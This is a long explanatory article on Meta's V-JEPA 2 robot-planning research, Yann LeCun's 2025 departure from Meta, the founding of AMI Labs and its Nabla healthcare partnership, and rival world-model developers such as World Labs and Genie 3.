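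The researchers also connected the encoder to Llama 3.1, one of Meta's language models. The combined system achieved the best results for its size on five of seven video question-answering tests. A JEPA encoder can evidently provide visual input to a language model, even though LeCun doubts that language models are a route to human-level intelligence.

The second stage of training added actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a robot arm on a table. The researchers used just under 62 hours of recordings, in four-second clips, and included failed attempts. Training needed no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded, but it did need the arm's recorded position, from which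 the researchers calculated the actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its change in orientation and one for how far it opens or closes.

The predictor was trained on two tasks. One was to predict the next embedding from the true embeddings of the frames so far. The other was to make a second prediction using its own first one, because without this training small errors could grow when the predictor was used for planning.

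### Choosing an action in embedding space

The robot receives its goal as a photograph. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the embedding that would result from each candidate action, and it uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions that minimize the distance between that embedding and the photograph's.

Suppose the gripper can only move left or right, and an embedding has two numbers instead of the 360,448 in V-JEPA 2-AC. The goal photograph's embedding is (6, 2). The planner begins with a wide bell curve centred on 0 cm and draws three moves from it. The distance between two embeddings is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, so a predicted embedding of (7, 1) is |7 − 6| + |1 − 2| = 2 from the goal.

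| Round | Candidate move | Predicted embedding | Distance from (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cm left | (−1, 1) | 8 |
| 1 | 1 cm right | (3, 1) | 4 |
| 1 | 5 cm right | (7, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 cm right | (4, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 cm right | (5.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 cm right | (6.5, 1) | 1.5 |

After the first round, the planner keeps the two best moves, 1 cm and 5 cm to the right. Their mean is 3 cm and their standard deviation is 2 cm, so it draws the next three moves from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. The two best moves of the second round have a mean of 4 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the search ends here, the planner chooses the mean, 4 cm to the right, although it never tried that move. The gripper moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

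V-JEPA 2-AC does the same with seven numbers per action. It draws 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and keeps the ten best from each. It scores candidates only by how far their predicted results are from the goal photograph. The experiments had no guardrails and no equivalent of the intrinsic cost and trained critic in LeCun's design.

### The robot tests

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in Droid, and trained it on nothing from either place. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings of robots, and the researchers then trained it further on all of Droid. Each model made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory, with these average success rates:

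| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 attempts per task. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 16 of 20 attempts but grasped it in only 13 of 20 when grasping was the whole task, even though placing the cup requires grasping it first. This may be due to chance or to the extra goal pictures the model received for the longer task. Chance is less likely to explain the large gaps between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo. However, Octo was the only imitation-trained model in the comparison, and Assran and colleagues cite newer ones that they did not test.

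In one of the laboratories, the researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training Cosmos further on Droid so that it responded to actions. Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of attempts but never grasped the cup, or picked up and placed either object. Both models grasped the box in 20% of attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates. Picking up and placing an object takes 18 actions, so the planning alone would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

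V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated each candidate action 150 times faster than Cosmos. This is a practical argument for planning with embeddings, since generating a video for each of thousands of actions would take too long. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from leaving out pixels, because the Cosmos model had 7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of JEPA training on success rates, because both baselines differed from V-JEPA 2-AC in their data and methods as well.

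Although the tests took place in two unfamiliar laboratories, the setup still depended on the camera's position. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the tasks. The model has to infer from the picture which way "left" and "forward" are for the arm, often without seeing the arm's base. When the researchers moved the camera around the table and compared the model's inferred actions with the real ones, the inferred directions rotated almost in proportion to the camera's angle. They say a short calibration with random movements could correct this, but they did not use one in the experiments. Because the model received a new image after every action, the robot could still get within 4 cm of its target, by a less direct route.

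### One action at a time

In all these robot experiments, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead. This was enough because the researchers chose tasks, or divided them into parts, so that every action that made the scene look more like the goal picture was also useful. This would not hold for picking up a cup and placing it across the table if the robot had only the final picture. Moving the empty gripper straight to the destination would probably make the scene look more like the goal, while going back for the cup would make it look less like it.

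The researchers therefore gave it three pictures, showing the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination and the cup in place. They allotted four actions to the first picture, ten to the second and four to the third. In LeCun's 2022 design, the upper level of a hierarchical JEPA is supposed to find such subgoals itself, but here the researchers chose them and the model worked out the movements to reach them.

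Assran and colleagues give two reasons why planning further ahead is difficult: errors accumulate when the model makes predictions from its own predictions, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. To illustrate the first, they turned a series of predicted embeddings back into pictures, and by the last frame a cup was slightly lower than in reality. They report that longer plans "worked reasonably well" in their setup but took more time to compute, and they give no success rates.

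DINO-WM planned somewhat further ahead. Its block-pushing goals were reachable within 25 simulator steps, and each prediction covered five steps, so a whole plan needed about five predictions in a row. Such plans were still much shorter than one for a commute, LeCun's example.

Both papers leave hierarchical planning to future work, and by June 2025 nobody at FAIR had published a hierarchical JEPA that could plan a robot's task.

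## Meta's 2025 push for superintelligence and LeCun's departure

In June 2025, the month FAIR published V-JEPA 2, Meta put its AI work under a new division and stepped up its development of language models. Mark Zuckerberg spent billions of dollars trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. LeCun kept his title of chief AI scientist, but he got a new boss, and Meta shifted money and attention away from his kind of research. In November he announced he was leaving.

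### Llama 4 and its test scores

Meta released its Llama 4 language model in April 2025. The model fell short of expectations and lagged behind its competitors, according to a November profile of LeCun in Fortune (2025). Its published test scores were also misleading, because Meta had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks. For example, if one version scored 80 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, and another scored 60 and 80, reporting the better result for each test would show 80 on both, although each version averages only 70.

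Outsiders noticed this almost immediately, and LeCun later confirmed it in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises: "Results were fudged a little bit." His position at Meta gives the admission some weight, but he also says he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him.

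Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, had blamed outsiders' failure to reproduce the scores on differences between the cloud services running the model, according to Particle News. Those differences could explain why one model did worse on some services than on others, but not the use of several versions.

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was furious, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined GenAI, the product division behind Llama 4. Only LeCun has described Zuckerberg's reaction this way, but the division's later breakup fits his account. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a Business Insider report that Meta broke up GenAI after releasing Llama 4. Meta formed a team called AGI Foundations out of the division in May and dissolved that team in August.

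### The Scale AI deal and the recruitment offers

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares and labels data for training AI systems. The price valued Scale AI at about $29 billion. Its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. Zuckerberg put him in charge of the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after the goal of building AI that surpasses human abilities. Wang also took over the TBD Lab, the group that develops Meta's most advanced models.

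Zuckerberg then tried to hire leading researchers from rival companies, with offers as high as $100 million. He reportedly offered far more to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before leaving for OpenAI in 2023 and later co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal, cited in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026, in Chinese), reported an offer worth up to $1.5 billion, assuming the largest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch turned it down, then joined a few months later for an undisclosed sum.

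LeCun was unsure whether the hiring campaign was wise and told the Financial Times that "the future will say". He called the recruits "completely LLM-pilled", meaning fully committed to large language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

### What a chief AI scientist controlled

In July 2025 Zuckerberg appointed a second chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction" at Meta Superintelligence Labs and work directly with Zuckerberg and Wang. Many people thought he was replacing LeCun. LeCun replied that his job had always been long-term research at FAIR. "My role and FAIR's mission are unchanged," he wrote in a post quoted in Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*.

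LeCun was right that the two jobs differed, but his own carried less authority than its title suggested. He directed FAIR only from 2013 to 2017, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, and became chief AI scientist in 2018. After that he concentrated on his own research, especially self-supervised learning, while others managed the laboratory. One of them was Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research. The Associated Press (2025) reported that she announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at the company. FAIR lost an experienced leader just before the reorganisation.

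LeCun did not control the language models either. In November 2025 he wrote that he had not worked directly on any version of Llama (summarised in Blockchain.News, *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models*, 2025). A small FAIR team in Paris built the first version, and GenAI built Llama 2, 3 and 4. He said his main contribution had been to argue for releasing Llama 2 openly, so that others could download and adapt it.

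He could therefore influence Meta's products only by persuading the people who ran them. He succeeded with the release of Llama 2 but says he usually failed to get FAIR's research adopted. In his account, the product teams passed over "really cool stuff" from FAIR in favor of safe, proven methods and fell behind as a result. The product teams might disagree, since an idea that works in a research paper can still be too slow or unreliable for a product. LeCun does not say which ideas he means.

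### FAIR under Meta Superintelligence Labs

After the reorganisation, LeCun reported to Wang instead of Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. Wang was less than half LeCun's age and had no background in research management. LeCun described him to the Financial Times as "young" and "inexperienced", though he added that Wang learned fast and knew what he did not know. LeCun thought Wang did not understand what would attract researchers or put them off.

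According to Particle News, LeCun said that Wang was not directing his work, and added, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." If so, the new reporting line mattered less for his daily work than as a sign of Meta's priorities. Wang was now responsible for building competitive language models, while LeCun was saying in public that such models would never lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun suspected that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying this.

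FAIR's purpose changed too. Its staff had been about as independent as academics, and few of their ideas had reached the GenAI division. In an August 2025 memo, Wang gave the laboratory a more active role, and one FAIR employee told Business Insider that the separation between research and products seemed to be ending. LeCun had complained that product teams ignored FAIR, but closer ties with those teams would probably not have helped JEPA. It was meant to be an alternative to language models, and a division built around them has most use for research that improves them.

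Two other changes are known only from press reports. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reports, citing Bloomberg, that LeCun had trouble getting money for fundamental research while Meta spent billions on new projects and prominent recruits. It also describes tighter rules on what FAIR could publish, which researchers there saw as limiting their academic freedom. Publication mattered a lot to them because the laboratory had built its reputation on open research.

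In the autumn Meta began cutting roughly 600 AI jobs across Meta Superintelligence Labs (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). Some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta was still trying to hire researchers for its language models, so the cuts were at least partly a choice about which kinds of work to fund.

### LeCun's resignation and the reasons for it

By 11 November 2025 the Financial Times had reported that LeCun was in early talks to raise money for a company that would build world models. On 19 November he told Meta's staff in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025), and announced it publicly on several social networks.

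LeCun did not complain about Meta in the posts. BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years* reports that he called the creation of FAIR his "proudest non-technical accomplishment". He thanked Zuckerberg and three other current or former executives, including Cox. He said the new company would continue the research programme he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere. He wanted the company to be independent because the technology would have uses in many industries, some far from Meta's business. Capital Brief quotes him describing independence as "a way to maximise its broad impact".

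LeCun gave a similar explanation two weeks later. He said that Zuckerberg "really likes" the project, but that over several months they had both come to see that its possible applications went well beyond Meta's main interests (Kantouar, 2025, *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI*). This is LeCun's account of Zuckerberg's view, and Zuckerberg has an obvious commercial reason to agree, because Meta earns its money from social networks and advertising and has little use for software that controls a factory.

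At a conference the same month, LeCun focused more on the industry as a whole. He said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that researchers who wanted to do something else had to leave it, a remark quoted in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). By then, his description applied to Meta too.

LeCun was much harsher in the Financial Times interview. Besides his remarks about Llama 4 and Wang, he said staying at Meta had become "politically difficult", apparently referring to internal politics. He said many people had already left Meta's AI organisation and more would follow. He also refused to soften his view of language models, saying, "I'm not wrong."

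According to press reports citing unnamed insiders, LeCun had considered leaving in mid-2025, when the restructuring reduced his team's influence. The reports also mention national politics, since LeCun criticised the Trump administration while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. Politics is less well supported as a reason for his decision than the dispute over research, which LeCun himself described at length.

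A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that LeCun was leaving and that a partnership was planned, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years*. Meta did not publicly answer his criticism of Wang in comparable detail, so accounts of what went wrong inside the company come mostly from LeCun and anonymous sources.

His two accounts can both be true. He described in the posts what the project would gain from independence, and in the interview why he no longer wanted to pursue it at Meta. His circumstances may also explain the change in tone. In November he was still an employee and hoped for an agreement with the company. By the time of the interview he was leaving and promoting a start-up whose appeal to investors depended on the idea that the large AI companies had chosen the wrong approach.

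The disagreement over strategy is the best-supported explanation because it does not depend on LeCun's own account alone. In the seven months before he resigned, Meta invested in Scale AI, created a new division and made cuts that reached FAIR. *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) also describes the split as a difference in vision. It is harder to judge how much personal friction with Wang contributed. LeCun's remarks show that he thought little of the arrangement, but he had plans for world models, and doubts about language models, years before Wang arrived.

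### A partner but not an investor

LeCun said from the start that Meta would be a partner of the new company. At the time, a person familiar with Meta's plans told Bloomberg that the details were still being finalised, and Meta's spokesperson would not describe them. In early December, LeCun said that Meta was a partner but not an investor, and that it was interested in some of the research results.

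Three months later, Meta and AMI Labs were still discussing the partnership, according to a March 2026 WIRED interview with LeCun cited in eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026). Meta had not invested in the company, and it was not among the five investors that BNN Bloomberg (2026) lists as leading the first funding round. LeCun has also suggested that Meta could become one of AMI Labs' first customers.

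AMI Labs could continue the research without a formal agreement. FAIR had published papers describing the methods behind I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 in detail, and several former Meta employees joined the new company.

It is less clear how much of the JEPA work continued at Meta. In June 2026 the company appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice president of AI research, the title Pineau had held. Song said the next frontier was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, and wanted them to be "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). An agent has to anticipate the results of its actions, so this priority leaves room for world models in principle, but it differs greatly from FAIR's experiments with robot arms and LeCun's plan to learn physics from video.

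### Meta's position in late 2026

The new division took more than a year to produce the results Zuckerberg wanted. Meta had planned to release two generative models, code-named Mango and Avocado, in the first half of 2026. By September it had released models that could compete with those of its rivals, along with a very cheap coding agent. That month it launched Muse, an agent that can send emails and shop online with the user's permission. Meta designed Muse to get the public to accept the technology, according to 凤凰网.

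Meta has therefore recovered much of the ground it lost with Llama 4, and it did so with language models, the technology LeCun wanted it to look beyond. That vindicates Zuckerberg's decision as a way to compete in 2026, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with LeCun over whether language models can eventually reach human-level intelligence.

The expensive recruits have been harder to keep. Tulloch announced on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving, one day after Meta launched Muse. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta released the agent and a new family of open models. But Meta was still hiring from its competitors. Two weeks earlier, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) had reported the arrival of Metz, who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Tulloch and others.

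## The founding of AMI Labs and Alex LeBrun's appointment

In mid-December 2025, before LeCun had left Meta, the founders of AMI Labs registered the company in Paris as PengyouCo SAS, with €10,000 of capital. *Pengyou* means "friend" in Mandarin, as *ami* does in French.

The French Tech Journal's *6 milestones* records an early change to the company's articles that divided its million shares into ordinary shares and preference shares with ten times the votes. This structure can give someone a majority of the votes without a majority of the shares. For example, a person with 100,000 preference shares would own 10% of the company but have 1,000,000 of the 1,900,000 votes, or about 53%, if all the other shares were ordinary. The timeline does not name the holders, and later investors may have negotiated different terms.

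### Registration, launch and funding

In December the Financial Times reported that the company was in talks with investors and hoped to raise €500 million at a valuation of €3 billion. heise online's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun* repeats these figures. It also presents Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, as a co-founder, though AMI Labs does not list him as one. On 18 December LeCun announced on LinkedIn that Alex LeBrun, the head of the French health-software company Nabla, would be chief executive. Smith reported the next day that LeCun would be executive chairman.

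PengyouCo became Advanced Machine Intelligence in January 2026, when its website went up. The company announced its first funding round, of $1.03 billion, on 10 March.

Many news reports merge these events. On 10 March eWeek described the company as "officially unveiled" that day, about two months after the website appeared. Desmarais (2026), in *French AI ‘Godfather’ Yann LeCun raises nearly $1 billion for startup*, reported that LeCun had "named a new CEO", although LeBrun had been appointed almost twelve weeks earlier. Axios (2026) made the opposite mistake on 14 January, when it called AMI a "$3.5 billion research outfit" while LeCun was still seeking that valuation and the company had not yet announced any investors who had agreed to it.

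According to The French Tech Journal, the company's vice president of finance had been working for it since November, before it was registered.

### The aims on the website

On its website, AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". The first three goals closely follow the post in which LeCun announced his departure from Meta. LeCun did not mention safety in the post, as Smith quotes it, but guardrails had been part of his design since 2022.

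The company then repeats LeCun's argument for JEPA without using the term, but acknowledges that generative training has been "astonishingly successful" for language. It says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails".

The fields it names are industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. It promises open publications and open-source software. It gives no dates or products and omits hierarchical planning, which LeCun's 2022 paper listed first among its open questions.

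### Who runs the company

A chief executive manages a company day to day and answers to its board of directors, which the chairman leads. An executive chairman also works inside the company. At AMI Labs, LeCun concentrates on the science and keeps his professorship at New York University, while LeBrun handles management, according to Becher.

LeCun's post at New York University is useful to the company. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* reports that Wancong Zhang, a doctoral student whom LeCun advises there, became an intern at AMI in May. Zhang is the lead author of an October 2026 paper on hierarchical planning. This overlap makes it hard to separate the university's research from the company's. The French Tech Journal's news pages report that during 2026 LeCun also joined 224 Ventures, a firm that invests in AI start-ups, and the scientific advisory board of Cellular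 Intelligence, which applies AI to medicine.

LeCun leads the board of AMI Labs, whereas at Meta he could only advise the executives who decided what to build. He picked Alex LeBrun, who had once worked directly for him, as chief executive, according to Forbes. The two are therefore less likely to clash than LeCun and Alexandr Wang were, but LeBrun may also find it harder to tell LeCun that a line of research is taking too long.

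### LeBrun's earlier companies

LeBrun studied at École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, then spent most of his career on software that handles language. In 2000 he founded VirtuOz, which Aleph's *Alexandre Lebrun* calls one of the first companies to make chatbots for businesses. Nuance, a speech-recognition company, bought it in 2012.

His second company, Wit.ai, let developers add spoken and written commands to their programs. Its software turned a sentence such as "Set the heating to 20 degrees" into an instruction and a number that a program could use. Facebook bought Wit.ai in January 2015. LeBrun joined Facebook and led engineering at FAIR, where LeCun was then director, until 2018.

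That year he founded Nabla with Delphine Groll and Martin Raison. Nabla makes an ambient scribe, an assistant that listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. According to Nabla (2025), more than 150 health systems and provider groups were using it by December 2025, and the company had raised $120 million. The French Tech Journal's *Alexandre LeBrun* gives 2024 as the end of his time as Nabla's chief executive, but Nabla's own announcement gives the end of 2025.

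Forbes called LeBrun a "seemingly unusual choice". He had built three companies and sold two of them, and he knew how a research laboratory works because he had run engineering at one. However, none of his companies had made robots or world models, and all three depended on language, which AMI Labs says is not where intelligence starts. LeBrun told Forbes that a large part of the attraction was the chance to apply world models to medicine. "Healthcare is my baby, and we know what problems we cannot solve today," he said.

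### The agreement with Nabla

Nabla announced its partnership with AMI on the same day LeCun announced LeBrun's appointment. LeBrun would step down as Nabla's chief executive but stay on as chairman and chief AI scientist, guiding its long-term technical strategy. Groll would run the company until the board found a successor. LeCun was already a founding investor in Nabla and a long-time adviser to the company.

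In return for its part in the partnership, Nabla gets "first access" to AMI's world models, or "privileged access" in LeBrun's words. It hopes to use them to become the first company with "FDA-certifiable" AI agents for healthcare, meaning agents that the US Food and Drug Administration would allow to act with some independence. (The agency itself speaks of clearing or approving medical devices.)

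Nabla calls the partnership exclusive but does not define the word. AMI might have agreed not to work with any other healthcare company, or just not with other makers of scribes. It is still free to work with companies in other industries, since The French Tech Journal reports a later partnership with the technology group G42 on physical and industrial AI. Nabla's announcement also leaves out the price, the length of the agreement and what AMI receives. AMI presumably gains a partner that already has hospitals as customers and knows how clinicians work.

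The announcement benefited Nabla before any model existed, because AI scribes are becoming hard to tell apart. Axios describes the partnership as a hedge against Abridge, a better-funded competitor.

### Why hallucination matters in medicine

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents in the same way as a true one. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg of a drug that most patients take at 10 mg, and a cough covers the number in the recording. A model trained to predict likely text may write "10 mg". Because the mistake is plausible, the doctor can easily miss it when checking the note, and the next clinician will read it as a record of what happened.

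Doctors now catch many such errors when they check the notes. According to Axios, AMI and Nabla want to take scribes "from copilots to full automation", which would remove that check. If a scribe wrote the wrong dose in one note out of 1,000, and doctors noticed nine of every ten mistakes, one note in 10,000 would stay wrong. Without the doctors, every mistake would remain, so an automated system would have to make a tenth as many to be as safe.

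Nabla names hallucination as one of the structural limits of LLMs and expects world models to help in several ways, including "what-if" analysis. This would apply the planning LeCun describes to a patient. Suppose a patient has high blood pressure (160) and slightly low potassium. A world model predicts that drug A would lower the pressure to 135 but reduce potassium below the safe limit, while drug B would lower the pressure to 140 without changing potassium. If the cost function adds a large penalty for unsafe potassium, the planner chooses drug B. A doctor could then inspect both predictions and the penalty, which is easier than working out why a language model recommended one drug over another.

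A model of this kind would be hard to train. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from recordings of robot arms, where the result of a movement is visible within seconds. In medical records, doctors chose each treatment based on how ill the patient was. If they gave the strongest drug to the sickest patients, more of those patients died, and a model trained only to predict what follows the drug may wrongly predict that giving it makes death more likely. Statisticians call this confounding, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

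Nabla also promises "deterministic" decisions, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This helps with auditing, but a deterministic system can still give the same wrong answer every time. A language model that always picks its most probable token is also deterministic, at least in principle, and it still hallucinates. A planner with a world model is not inherently deterministic, since V-JEPA 2-AC searched for its actions by random sampling.

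A JEPA does not write text, and Nabla expects world models to complement LLMs. A language model would therefore probably still draft the notes, and it could still get the dose wrong unless the world model or another check caught the error.

Nabla's *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026) pointed out that American medicine has more than 40 core specialties and over 130 subspecialties. It suggested that world models could adapt to the small ones better than LLMs because they learn more efficient representations, but gave no results to support this. It cited clinical research which found that doctors spent less time on their notes, but that research tested Nabla's existing assistant.

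Regulators have begun allowing autonomous AI in medicine without waiting for world models. By early 2026, Utah was running a pilot in which an AI renewed prescriptions on its own. Offcall's *What Is a World Model?*, a newsletter for doctors, includes an emergency physician's objection that "A refill isn't always just a refill". Still, renewing a familiar drug is a much narrower task than the autonomous care that Nabla describes.

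### Interests on both sides

LeBrun runs AMI and chairs Nabla, while LeCun chairs AMI and owns part of Nabla. HV Capital and Cathay Innovation invested in Nabla and later in AMI, as Nabla's announcement and Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) show.

This is a conflict of interest whenever the two companies' interests differ. Suppose AMI builds a medical model, and Nabla offers €5 million a year for first use of it while Abridge offers €20 million. AMI's other shareholders would do better if it accepted Abridge's offer, while Nabla's would do better under the existing agreement, and LeBrun owes a duty to both companies. The usual remedy is for people with interests on both sides to disclose them and leave the decision to others. Nabla disclosed the posts and LeCun's investment and said its board supported the change, but its announcement contains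 no rule about who would decide in such a case.

A less visible risk is that AMI might choose its research to suit Nabla, though there is little sign of this so far. The papers that The French Tech Journal linked to AMI's researchers in early October 2026 dealt with robots and financial data, not patients.

The ties also have advantages. LeBrun knows what Nabla's customers need, and investors in both companies have less reason to favour one over the other. Overlapping ties are common in this small circle. LeCun and Pascale Fung, a fellow founder, advise Alpha Intelligence Capital, one of AMI's investors, and a partner at the investment firm 20VC came in through an earlier relationship with LeBrun.

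Nabla appointed Brian Manning chief executive in July 2026. He came from Bamboo Health, a care-coordination company, and started immediately, according to Healthcare Dive. Nabla now has a chief executive who does not work for AMI and can negotiate with it, but Manning answers to a board led by LeBrun, whom Nabla (2026) announced as executive chairman. LeBrun is also chief AI officer, responsible for Nabla's AI strategy, model development and research, according to HIT Consultant's *Nabla Names Former Bamboo Health Executive Brian Manning as CEO* (2026). These duties add considerably to his work running AMI, a billion-dollar start-up.

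The partnership had produced no announced product by October 2026. Offcall recorded LeCun and LeBrun discussing their plans for healthcare at a Nabla conference early in the year. In an interview after his appointment, Manning still described the benefits as yet to come, saying Nabla "will benefit greatly" from AMI's work. The French Tech Journal, which followed AMI closely through early October, reported only appointments at Nabla. Ten months is a short time for basic research to reach a hospital, so the absence of a product is weak evidence against using world models in medicine, but the case for them still rests on the two companies' expectations.

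### The other founders

AMI Labs lists seven founders, though the French Tech Journal credits LeCun and LeBrun with founding the company. The other five are Michael Rabbat, Pascale Fung, Laurent Solly, Min Lin and Saining Xie. Six of the seven had worked at Meta, and Lin appears to be the exception.

Rabbat, the vice president of world models, has the closest connection to the research the company started from. He worked at FAIR in Montreal and co-wrote the papers on I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, as well as the October 2026 paper on hierarchical planning.

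Fung is chief research and innovation officer. She specializes in speech and dialogue at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and was a senior research director at FAIR. She was the senior author of a widely cited survey of hallucination in language models, so AMI has expertise in the problem Nabla most wants it to solve. Her recent interest is in wearable assistants. According to the French Tech Journal, her examples include one that helps its user navigate the Paris metro and one that helps with making pastry. The pastry assistant would have to see what the user has done so far and predict what would happen if they added the butter now.

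Solly, the chief operating officer, ran Facebook's business in France and later Meta's in Europe. He is not a researcher, but he knows the large companies that AMI hopes to partner with.

AMI Labs gives Lin's name but no other details. Lin is probably the Sea AI Lab researcher who was first author of the 2013 paper "Network In Network". Sea AI Lab is in Singapore, one of the four cities where AMI has an office. "Network In Network" introduced two techniques that designers of image-recognition networks soon adopted widely.

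Xie is chief science officer and, like LeCun, has taught at New York University. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* describes him as a leading researcher in visual representation learning, the study of how networks turn images into useful embeddings. He helped develop the Masked Autoencoder, I-JEPA's main pixel-predicting rival. With William Peebles, he also designed the diffusion transformer, a type of network that OpenAI then used for its video generator Sora. He therefore knows from his own work what generating pixels can achieve, and several of AMI's competitors are building their world models that way.

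## The other world-model developers at the January 2026 launch

When AMI Labs put up its website in January 2026, it had a research programme but no model to show. Several other developers already had working systems they called world models. Some of these produced 3D scenes or interactive video, and others trained game-playing agents or made artificial footage for robots and cars to learn from.

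### World Labs and explicit 3D scenes

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, co-founded World Labs in 2024. She agrees with LeCun that language is not enough. "The universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things," she wrote in a post quoted in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). But her company's first product renders places, whereas LeCun wants a model that predicts without rendering anything.

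That product, Marble, takes text, photographs, video or a rough 3D layout and produces a scene users can move through. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes the main output as Gaussian splats, a large set of semitransparent particles, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. To draw a view, a computer finds the particles along each line of sight and blends them from front to back. If a particle with a brightness of 0.9 and an opacity of 0.6 is in front of a solid wall with a brightness of 0.4, the pixel's brightness is 0.6 × 0.9 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.7. The particles stay in place when the viewer turns away, so the wall looks the same when the viewer turns back.

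Marble can also export a scene as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. One kind of mesh has little detail and is meant for rough physics simulation, such as making a dropped ball land on the scene's floor. Marble does not itself predict how the ball will fall, and World Labs left interaction with the scenes to future models.

World Labs opened Marble to everyone in November 2025. On 21 January 2026, the same month AMI's website appeared, the company added a public interface that let other companies' software request scenes, as World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) explains. In February it raised $1 billion from investors including AMD, Nvidia and the design-software company Autodesk, which invested $200 million, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026).

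In September 2026 World Labs introduced a more general model, Atlas. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says that the model works with text, images, camera positions and depth maps, which record how far away each point in an image is. Atlas attaches every image to the position in space from which a camera would have taken it. When a user asks for a new view, it generates one that agrees with the images it already has and invents whatever they do not show. In one example, Atlas received a single photograph of a garden and generated an aerial view that showed the garden accurately but invented everything else. With two more photographs, of a cottage and the main house, the whole scene was accurate.

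Atlas also brought World Labs closer to robotics, as did the company's purchase of the robotics firm SceniX in July. Atlas can reconstruct a building from 24 frames of phone video, then generate what a simulated robot's cameras would record as the robot moved through it. It can also help developers build simulations in which objects move when a robot touches them.

On 28 September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. Oreskovic reports that the companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, and that Li would become AMD's chief scientist. World Labs released Atlas with its own tools and developer interface on 12 November. A week earlier it had released a demonstration that streams up to 15 frames per second as the user moves the camera. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) acknowledges that this streaming needs a powerful processor in a data centre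 and costs more than drawing a finished 3D scene on the user's own device.

### Genie 3 and interactive video

Google DeepMind previewed Genie 3 in August 2025. A user describes a place in text and then moves around in it. The model generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without a stored 3D scene. It produces 24 frames per second, according to VentureBeat.

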